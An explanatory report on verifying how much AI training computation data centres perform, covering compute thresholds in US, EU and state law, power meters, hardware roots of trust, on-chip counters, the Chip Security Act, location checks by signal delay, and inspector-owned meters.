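# Verifying computation with power meters and hardware roots of trust

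## Measuring computation by its electricity, and what a root of trust adds

Compute verification means checking, from outside an organisation, how much computing its data centres do and what the computing is for. The idea comes from proposals to regulate artificial intelligence by the amount of computation used to develop it. A law might require a developer to report a model, or a treaty might forbid the model, if developing it takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Enforcing either rule requires checking that number. One proposed tool is the power meter, since a processor cannot calculate without drawing electricity. Another is the hardware root of trust, a small protected component that signs a chip's reports about itself so that the recipient can establish which device produced them. The operator is the party that runs the processors and may have a reason to hide some of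 the work, and the verifier is the regulator, inspector or treaty partner who checks it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing chips, gives three reasons why computation is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. First, large training runs need buildings full of machines that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Second, governments can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from particular buyers. Third, computation can be measured in operations, which are elementary calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers, so a rule can refer to a definite amount. Developers can also estimate the number of operations before training starts, and so find out in advance whether the rule will apply. But this number is a proxy that measures the effort put into a model and only loosely what the model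 can do. Ansari counts better algorithms among the threats to the whole approach because they produce the same model with fewer operations.

### The thresholds in law

The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to tell the US government about any model trained with more than that. The order (Federal Register, 2023) also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory reach 10^20 operations per second.

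The European Union and California have compute thresholds in force at the end of 2026. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and mitigate risks and report serious incidents. California's Senate Bill 53 keeps the American figure of 10^26. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run.

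Two more states follow in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the governor signed in December 2025, combines the 10^26 threshold with a computing cost above $100 million. Lawmakers had reportedly agreed to amend the text after the signing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). The signed version also covers models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost exceeds $5 million. The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a similar Illinois act for models above set computational thresholds.

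At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified benchmark of their skill at cyber operations, and developers take part voluntarily. Compute thresholds are still debated, however. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller developers, and put the leading models at roughly 10^27. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. Ansari cites an estimate that the computing behind frontier models has doubled about every six months.

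None of these figures is checked by a meter. Ansari reviewed the EU, the US and the UK in April 2026 and found that all three relied on what developers reported about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking it. California's Department of Technology must reconsider the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must weigh whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under it. In November 2026 the state also published recommendations for mandatory independent verification during training. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises these recommendations, which are not yet law.

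### How much, what kind, and where

A verifier may want to know how much computation ran, what kind it was, or where it ran, and evidence about one of these can be useless for another. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists classifying workloads, verifying workloads and verifying chip location as separate unsolved problems.

The kind of computation matters because the laws above count training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference uses the finished model to produce outputs, running data through it in one direction, which is called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead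 Telemetry*), so training on a text takes roughly three times as many operations as running the model over it.

That ratio doesn't help someone who has only a total, because a month's electricity bill could come from one training run or from millions of answers to customers. The legal categories also don't exactly match the physical ones. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters based on the grades. The processor is performing inference when it produces the attempts, but on a plain reading, California's law counts that work toward the training total.

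Location matters most for export controls and treaties. US controls on advanced chips depend on where the chips end up, and Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to verify this after the sale. A meter on a known building establishes the location of whatever it measures, but gives no information about undeclared buildings.

### From operations to watt-hours

The number of operations equals the energy used divided by the energy per operation. In the following example, each chip sustains 4×10^14 operations per second and accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Both figures are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements of any particular chip.

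At that speed 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds. Multiplied by 1.4 kilowatts, this comes to 3.5×10^14 joules, or about 97 gigawatt-hours. An operator who wants to finish in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, needs about 29,000 chips and a steady supply of about 40 megawatts. The energy per operation is 3.5 picojoules, that is, 3.5 trillionths of a joule. The same assumptions give the scale of the other figures:

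| Operations | Source of the figure | Energy | Power over 100 days | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Order 14110, biological data | 97 MWh | 40 kW | 29 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 9.7 GWh | 4 MW | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | Order 14110, California, New York | 97 GWh | 40 MW | 29,000 |
| 10^27 | Sacks, on leading models | 970 GWh | 400 MW | 290,000 |

The threshold in the top row would be hard to police with the same instrument as the others, because a run of 10^23 operations would add only a thousandth, or 40 kilowatts, to the load of the 40-megawatt building. For comparison, Ansari gives about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, an openly released language model, which is an average of 150 kilowatts.

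The example also shows that a cluster could produce a model above Order 14110's reporting threshold for models while staying below its threshold for clusters. The 29,000 chips together sustain about 1.2×10^19 operations per second, so the cluster would have exceeded its threshold only if the chips' theoretical peak were more than eight times their sustained speed.

If the operator replaces the chips with ones that use half the energy per operation, the run of 10^26 operations takes 49 gigawatt-hours, and a legal cap of 97 gigawatt-hours permits 2×10^26 operations. A regulator who sets a limit in watt-hours therefore has to lower it as chips improve or let it loosen. If the limit is in operations instead, the regulator has to find out which chips the meter is measuring. Knowing the chips is not quite enough, because the energy per operation also varies with the task on the same chip.

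### Where to take the reading

The innermost place to measure is the processor itself, using on-chip telemetry: readings from the chip's own sensors that software can collect while it works. Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings that Nvidia's management software offers on all the company's graphics processors since the Pascal generation: the load on the processor and on its memory, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They take each reading once a second, which does not measurably slow the work and requires no access to the operator's code, data or model. The weakness is that the readings reach the verifier through software on the operator's machine.

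Every other place needs an off-chip meter, an instrument outside the processor that the verifier owns. It can sit on the cable that supplies a chip or server, where the signal is still detailed. That detail could reveal an operator's trade secrets. Rahman and Tajdari cite experiments in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a processor's power cable. A meter on the rack, the cabinet that holds many servers, measures the combined power of their processors, fans and network equipment. One on the building's supply also includes cooling and lighting. The last place is the utility connection, where the grid meets the site, and a reading there leaves out any electricity the site generates.

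A verifier could measure the cluster in the example with anything from a single meter to 29,000 sensors. Most facilities already have the single meter, and Ansari rates facility power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection, but notes that power alone does not distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation. What a reading includes also depends on where it is taken. The 1.4 kilowatts in the example include cooling, so a sensor on the chip would show less, and a verifier who compares the two readings needs to know how much less to expect. Comparing them tests one instrument against the other. Rahman and Tajdari did this on a small scale, comparing a desktop processor's reported power with a smart plug's reading at the wall for 49 workloads.

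### What a root of trust does

A number that arrives through the operator's software is only as good as the operator's word. A hardware root of trust is meant to improve on that, and it works in a fixed order:

1. During manufacture, the component receives or generates a private key, in a place from which ordinary software cannot read it. The maker signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device.
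2. When someone switches the device on, the first instructions come from read-only memory. Software cannot alter them, so every start begins in the same way.
3. This start-up code computes a fingerprint of the firmware, the low-level software that runs the device, before letting it run. A change to the firmware changes the fingerprint. Engineers call this step measuring the firmware, although it has nothing to do with measuring power.
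4. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number. The device joins it to the fingerprint and, in a metering scheme, to the latest readings, and signs the whole with its private key. The signed statement is an attestation.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and the maker's certificate, confirms that the random number is the right one, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

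The random number prevents an operator from resending an old statement, and comparing the fingerprints exposes altered firmware. Open-source designs for roots of trust already exist, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, and either a processor or an off-chip meter can include one.

If every check succeeds, the verifier has good grounds to believe that a genuine device with approved firmware signed these numbers after the request went out. The numbers could still be wrong. For example, if somebody tampers with the circuit that feeds a power sensor so that it registers half the real current, the approved firmware will sign the wrong value, and the signature will be valid.

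Rahman and Tajdari state two guarantees that their detection method needs against an operator who owns the hardware. The operator must be unable to switch off the readings or alter them at the hardware level, or to feed invented readings into the verifier's channel. Signatures protect against invented readings as long as the private key stays secret, but they do little to prevent interference with the sensor. An attestation identifies a device but not its location, and even a full set of valid attestations doesn't reveal chips that the verifier never registered.

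Verification therefore depends partly on physical protection, which comes in different strengths. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone interfered with it, as a broken seal does. A tamper-resistant device makes interference difficult, for instance because its circuit is embedded in resin. A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion and erases its keys or shuts down. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites, rather than for a device that nobody can break into. That seems the right target, but it requires the verifier to visit, because a broken seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it.

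### Who might be hiding the work

How much of this a scheme needs depends on the adversary. The weakest is a cloud tenant who rents processors and wants to pass off training as something else. According to Rahman and Tajdari, such a tenant controls the programs it runs but not the machine's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, or the hardware. The cloud provider can take readings that the tenant cannot alter. The tenant can still disguise the work, or divide it among several providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold, a practice known as compute structuring. A root of trust adds little here if the provider is honest.

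An operator who owns the hardware is in a much stronger position than a tenant. It controls all the software, decides which job runs when, and keeps the machines in its own building, where nobody else monitors them at night. Signed readings, tamper protection and verifier-owned meters matter most in this case, because the power readings come from the operator itself rather than from an independent provider. Rahman and Tajdari stress that the backward pass uses energy whether a tenant or an owner runs it.

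A state can do whatever an owner can, with better laboratories, and it has powers that no company has. It decides whether inspectors may enter, and it can pressure the utility whose records a verifier might otherwise use as a cross-check. If the chip maker falls under its jurisdiction, the first step of the attestation is also in doubt, because the state might compel the maker to issue genuine certificates for devices that report whatever the state likes. Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaty verification needs most, including on-chip metering, are the least mature.

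## The case for meters built into the chip

If a chip counted its own operations, the verifier would not have to convert watt-hours into operations, and the chip would keep counting if the operator moved it to another building. Two reports from January 2024 brought versions of this idea into US policy. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued that data-centre chips could verify and enforce rules using security features like those already in phones. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation studied two mechanisms for export control: a licence that a chip needs to keep working, and a limit on which chips can exchange data at high speed.

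Kulp and Aarne each co-wrote a longer statement of the case a year later. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research funder ARIA, proposes a complete design.

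### Why put the meter in the chip

Very few companies make advanced AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues name TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design and ASML for manufacturing equipment, and note that most firms in this supply chain are in countries allied with the United States. A meter in Nvidia's next design would therefore reach a large share of the chips that leading developers buy. It would also affect few other chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent (one in 400,000) of all chips produced as of 2023.

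A meter built into the chip also travels with it. If a dealer ships half of a building's processors abroad, the building's meter shows only that consumption fell, but the next report from each processor's own meter, or the absence of one, alerts the verifier.

Petrie and colleagues emphasize privacy most. Major states won't restrict their own AI work without assurance that rivals are doing the same, but ordinary inspection would expose code, data and models to those rivals. Ideally, a third party would inspect everything and report only whether each side is complying. Petrie and colleagues think an institution that all the major powers would trust to do this is extremely hard to find, so they want the hardware to do it instead. A signed total reveals how much computing took place but nothing about the program that ran.

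Built-in meters might also benefit chip companies commercially. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government confident about how a buyer uses its chips might have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, so chip companies could keep selling there. They add that this confidence "might need to be extremely high" before a government rolls back existing controls. Chip designers might also want to enforce their own terms of sale. Some customers, for example, have breached Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of its cheaper gaming processors to train AI models.

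All this applies to chips that nobody has made yet. Changes to a chip take a long time to reach the market, so O'Gara and colleagues conclude that research has to start before governments know which rules they will want. Verifiers also cannot use a counter introduced in one generation to monitor older chips that are still running.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting is the simplest use of a meter in the chip. It could work as follows:

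1. The maker gives the verifier a list of the chips it has sold, with the public key of each, so the verifier knows how many reports to expect.
2. Inside each chip, a counter adds up the operations that the arithmetic units complete. The counter is monotonic, meaning that it can go up but never down.
3. At fixed intervals, the verifier asks each chip for an attestation of its count, signed with the chip's own key.
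4. The verifier checks each signature, subtracts the chip's previous count from the new one, and adds up the differences for all the chips.
5. If a chip doesn't report, the verifier assumes that it ran at full speed since its last report, unless an inspector finds otherwise.

In the earlier example of 29,000 chips running for 100 days, each chip would report about 3.5×10^21 operations, for a total of 10^26. If 290 of the chips (1%) sent no reports, and each had a theoretical peak of 10^15 operations per second, those chips could have performed at most 2.5×10^24 operations. That is only 2.5% of the 10^26 total, but it is a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The number of non-reporting chips a verifier can tolerate therefore depends on the limit it is enforcing.

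The parties also have to agree on what counts as one operation, because the same chip completes more operations per second when it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

If the total number of operations performed by all of a company's chips is below the threshold, no model trained only on those chips can have exceeded it, and the verifier doesn't need to know what the chips were doing. The company doesn't have to reveal the exact total either. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that authenticate one another's reports and combine them so that the verifier learns only that a single claim is true, such as that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations.

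The ceiling is useless for a large cloud company, because serving customers alone takes its chips past 10^26 operations. So the verifier also needs to know what kind of work the chips are doing.

### From a total to a kind of work

Workload classification means sorting computation into types, such as training and inference, from the pattern of a chip's activity. A monitor inside the chip could use more detailed signals than an outside meter, including memory traffic and messages to other chips. It could classify the work there and sign only the result, for instance that the chip spent 80 percent of its operations on training, so the detailed record would never leave the chip. The classification would still be inferred from patterns of activity, which an operator can try to change.

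Training a leading model requires very fast communication among thousands of chips, so the connections between them provide another clue. O'Gara and colleagues propose verifying which chips are working together. One approach is to encrypt the links, so that each chip needs the right keys to exchange data with its neighbours. The keys could then identify those neighbours, and could also limit how many chips can join a cluster.

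Detailed workload verification checks a developer's account of a particular training run. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a method in which the chip periodically records a fingerprint of the model's parameters during training. The developer keeps the full parameters, the training code and the data. Later, the verifier picks one stretch of the run and asks for the parameters at its start and end, which must match the recorded fingerprints. The verifier then repeats the training for that stretch and checks that it produces nearly the same final parameters. An exact match isn't realistic, because small rounding differences build up when processors repeat a long calculation.

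Repeating a few randomly chosen stretches of a run takes far less computation than repeating all of it, and it makes a false account risky for the operator. However, it confirms only that the declared run took place, and the operator may also have carried out an undeclared one. Combining this method with compute accounting, which can reveal undeclared work, is much more effective than using either alone. If the chips record 10^26 operations and the declared work accounts for 9×10^25, the operator still has to explain the other 10^25.

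Shavit's check requires someone to see the code and data for the chosen stretch. A company might accept this from its national regulator, but rival states would hardly accept it from each other. Petrie and colleagues try to remove the need for this access by moving the checking into the hardware.

### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) design adds a second processor to each AI chip. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, and can access all data and instructions that go in or out. A protective enclosure surrounds both processors and the AI chip's memory. Several AI chips can also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor.

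Because the guarantee processor has access to the work, it could run the verifier's checks locally and release only a signed answer, without revealing the model or the data. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could confirm how much computing went into a model, which training techniques the developer used, or how the model scored on a safety test. For work spread over many chips, the guarantee processors would encrypt their communications and combine their results.

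If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs the claims. It can also disable the AI chip permanently by burning out microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The whole design depends on the enclosure, and it is unclear whether any enclosure could withstand attack by a state's laboratories.

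In its basic form, a flexHEG device only responds to queries. Its firmware can also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model beyond a certain size unless the developer includes particular safety features. The chip's owner alone could set these rules, or a group of states could set them and change them only by agreement. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that each state's engineers can check it for hidden functions. Publishing the design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, so all the parties would also have to be satisfied with how the supply chain is monitored.

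To keep the devices up to date, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months, say, and block the AI chip if none arrives. This looks awkward under joint control, because if every update needs the consent of several states, any one of them could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. A treaty would need a voting rule that prevents this, or a way to keep the old rules in force during a dispute.

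Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. They describe a research programme, and the closest existing technology to the design is a feature that Nvidia sells for a different purpose.

### What current chips can sign

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine that processes it. A hospital might use it to analyse patient records on a rented processor without exposing them to the cloud company. The hospital needs to know that the processor is genuine and its firmware unaltered. Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100, released in 2022, can therefore sign an attestation of both.

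A usage meter would need the same foundations, plus trustworthy readings. The table below compares these requirements with what Nvidia's publicly documented features provide.

| A usage meter needs | Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 |
|---|---|
| A private key for each chip | Present, with a certificate from Nvidia |
| Secure boot of the monitor, so that only approved monitoring code can run | Partly present: the chip checks its own firmware, but the software that passes on the readings runs on the operator's computer |
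| A protected read path, so that nothing can alter a reading between the sensor and the signature | Missing: readings pass through the operator's software |
| Signed telemetry | Missing: the attestation covers identity, firmware and settings, not power or use |
| A running total that survives restarts | Missing: the chip's energy total starts again from zero when the operator reloads the driver |

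A chip today can therefore prove what it is but not how much computation it has done. The missing parts might not all require new hardware, since the chip already has a key and checks its own firmware. Nvidia could probably have that firmware count operations and sign the count. An operator could still interfere with the chip physically.

When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, confidential computing also didn't yet cover work spread over several processors, which includes training any large model. Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would add this.

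### The Chip Security Act

Legislation has advanced furthest on location. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, targets smuggling, particularly the diversion to China of chips sold legally to other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. The final text was due within days, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

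A full text from June gives a good idea of the contents, though the final version may differ. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the act to the House defence bill. His amendment gives the Secretary of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can take several forms:

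- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a trusted company that it can account for all the chips (the amendment calls these attestations, but they are a company's word and not a device's signature)
- a "ping" to a trusted server, which checks the chip's location
- any other method that the Secretary considers reliable enough

The amendment doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, and it leaves out chips in the United States. It also doesn't require any chip to report how much computing it has done. The Secretary must complete a study of stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, within two years, and may then make some of them compulsory within two more years.

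The *Chip Security Act* became weaker on its way through Congress. The May 2025 version required location verification in every covered chip within 180 days (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, criticises the longer deadlines. It also criticises the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move chips before they arrive. The March text, which the post quotes, required Commerce's final rule to make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering, but under the June amendment the rule "may" include such a requirement.

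The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

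Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence that chips can be tracked. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip is in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Eastland reports that Nvidia has since announced that it will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI processors) outside the United States to use the software. Nvidia can hardly maintain that tracking is infeasible while requiring it of some customers, although catching smugglers who try to defeat it is harder than monitoring customers who cooperate.

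### Checking location by signal delay

Location checking by ping relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip:

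maximum distance = (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or in mainland China. Replies to servers in other cities would narrow the area further, since the chip must be within range of every server.

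The operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Sending the traffic through a computer in Singapore would disguise the chip's network address, but the signal would still have to travel to China and back. A late reply doesn't show where the chip is, because either distance or a slow network could have caused the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables don't run straight, and the chip needs time to sign, so an honest operator can fail the test if the nearest server is too far away. The verifier therefore needs servers fairly close to the data centres it checks.

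The method also depends on the key staying in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in a device near the server, and that device would answer in the chip's place.

A ping can run on the keys and network connections that chips already have, so it is compatible with the June amendment, which does not require new hardware. Infobae reports MIT Technology Review's judgement that a ping is harder to evade than audits or company statements. It also cites a September 2026 finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that a ping is the cheapest of the three.

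A successful ping gives no information about how a chip is being used, because the chip sends the same reply whether it is idle, answering customers' questions or training a model above a legal threshold. The chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it, because a customer can rent a processor from another continent. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes Chinese companies that train AI models in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Every chip in such a data centre could pass a location check. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips from abroad.

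Location checks could still help with compute accounting, which starts from a list of chips. The June amendment lets the Secretary keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman sensibly argues that the record should be compulsory because a future treaty would need it.

According to Infobae, Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Kulp and colleagues studied similar licensing at RAND. If each licence covered a fixed number of operations, the chip would need a counter so that it could stop at the limit, much like a prepaid electricity meter.

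## The case for meters outside the chip, owned by the inspector

The processors already running in data centres have no trustworthy counter inside them, and replacing them all would take years, so a verifier who wants evidence about these machines has to attach an instrument to them. Supporters also think this approach is safer, because the reading bypasses the operator's software.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the most detailed case. Their RAND working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and assumes that two rival states have agreed on rules for large-scale AI, meaning thousands of chips running for months. Each side would cheat if it could do so unnoticed. The verifier must therefore confirm that declared work ran as described, that it met the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no secret ones exist. Baker and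 colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of what it ran | The verifier may distrust the maker, and hardware flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Nobody has solved the analysis, and the best taps need redesigned hardware |
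| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power or other physical quantities, which the declared work must account for | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Cheaters may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

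Each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The layers also protect one another. For example, tampering with thousands of meters takes people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But they expect operators to be able to circumvent the three technical layers until research advances substantially.

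### Why rivals would distrust each other's chips

With on-chip verification, the same processor does the work and reports on it. Baker and colleagues see this as a commercial problem as well as a technical one, since making the reporting more secure can slow the chip or delay its release. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million processors at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Under a treaty between the United States and China, at least one side would also have to rely on chips its rival designed.

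Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build advanced processors that two rival states could both trust. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and invites corrections from experts. Cankaya cites researchers who showed how to sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing only the trace elements that control how its transistors behave. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would have trouble detecting the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

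A separate meter can be simple, and the verifier can choose suppliers it trusts to make it. If the design is flawed, replacing the meters costs far less than replacing the processors. Baker and colleagues admit that dedicated security devices also have a poor record, but they consider the problem easier to solve in such devices.

The other advantage is that an outside meter responds to a physical quantity, whereas an operator can replay old on-chip telemetry while the chip does something else. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that to fool an outside probe, the operator has to change how the work runs, which slows it down. This holds only as long as nobody interferes with the probe.

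### How the meters work

The most detailed readings come from a coil around the cable that supplies a single processor. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, which is a long spiral of wire that loops around the cable. When the current in the cable changes, so does the magnetic field around it, and the changing field induces a voltage in the coil:

voltage = M × rate of change of the current

M is a constant that depends on the coil's dimensions and number of turns. Electronics add up the voltage over time to recover the variations in the current. The installer doesn't have to cut the cable, but the loop must go around the supply wires only, because the current in the return wires would cancel the field.

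A Rogowski coil cannot measure how much energy a processor uses, because a steady current induces no voltage in it. Constant currents of ten and fifty amperes both give a reading of zero. Gargiulo and Kulp's coil registers variations between 34 Hz and 30 MHz, so it also misses slower ones, such as the training cadence, in which power rises and falls about once a second as many processors compute and then exchange results. The coil can detect these slow changes only indirectly, through the faster ripple in the current, which differs between phases of the work.

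To measure energy, the verifier needs a sensor that also responds to steady current. It could use a Hall-effect sensor, which measures the magnetic field itself, or a shunt, which is a small resistor placed in the circuit so that the voltage across it is proportional to the current. A shunt is simple, but fitting one means interrupting the supply.

Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million samples a second in five-second recordings, a higher rate than they needed. The signal from AI work lay mostly below 20,000 cycles per second, and keeping only one sample in 256, about 39,000 a second, hardly affected their results. They tested an Nvidia H200 NVL, a card with its own supply cable. Many data-centre processors are instead modules on a shared board, with no separate cable to clamp. Measuring those precisely may require changes to the server, as Baker and colleagues note, so an outside meter can be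 hard to add to existing machines.

A rack meter is easier to install. It measures the alternating current that enters the rack, multiplies it by the voltage, and averages the result over at least one cycle of the mains, which lasts a fiftieth or a sixtieth of a second. The servers' power supplies also smooth out rapid changes. The rack meter therefore misses most of the fast signal that the coil picks up, but it does measure energy. It can show the training cadence only if it reports often enough. Following a one-second cycle takes more than two readings a second, because averaging over a full second would flatten the rise and fall almost completely.

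A building needs only a few standard meters. A billing meter that records 15-minute averages measures total consumption well, but each average covers about 900 cycles of the training cadence and so hides it. A faster meter at the same point might detect a large training run, because thousands of processors change their consumption together. The verifier also has to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment.

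At 72 chips per rack, the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would need only about 400 rack meters. But Baker and colleagues think narrow error margins may require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide.

### Two ways to use a reading

A verifier can interpret power readings by training a classifier, a program that learns to recognise forbidden work from examples. Gargiulo and Kulp trained one on labelled recordings, and it distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on a single processor. A verifier needs similar examples from the machines it monitors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect classification from power readings to be difficult when the operator is a state. It becomes more feasible if the operator grants temporary access to its code, because the verifier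 can then make recordings and know what was running. The operator may still evade the classifier by inventing a form of training that resembles none of the examples.

The other way is to record permitted work and investigate anything that doesn't match. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which every declared job has an expected pattern of power use. The verifier obtains the pattern by running the job on similar hardware under its own control, or the operator derives it from a model of the job. This method needs no examples of forbidden work, so it can catch new kinds, but it also raises an alarm whenever the operator starts a new kind of permitted work. It would suit a site that serves a fixed set of approved models much better than a cloud company whose customers run new programs every day. An operator might also be able to run a declared job in fewer hours while preserving its pattern,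 and use the remaining time for something else.

A verifier can also compare totals without looking at patterns. In the example, 29,000 chips over 100 days provide about 70 million chip-hours. If the meters show the chips active throughout, and the operator declares training runs totalling 8×10^25 operations, those runs would take about 56 million chip-hours at 4×10^14 operations per second per chip. That leaves 14 million chip-hours for the operator to explain.

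The verifier has to assume that the operator works efficiently, because otherwise a fast operator could finish early and use the spare time in secret. Under that assumption, an honest operator with inefficient software could not account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve its software, possibly in return for a share of the savings. Rival states might hesitate to help each other in this way.

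### Installing and guarding the meters

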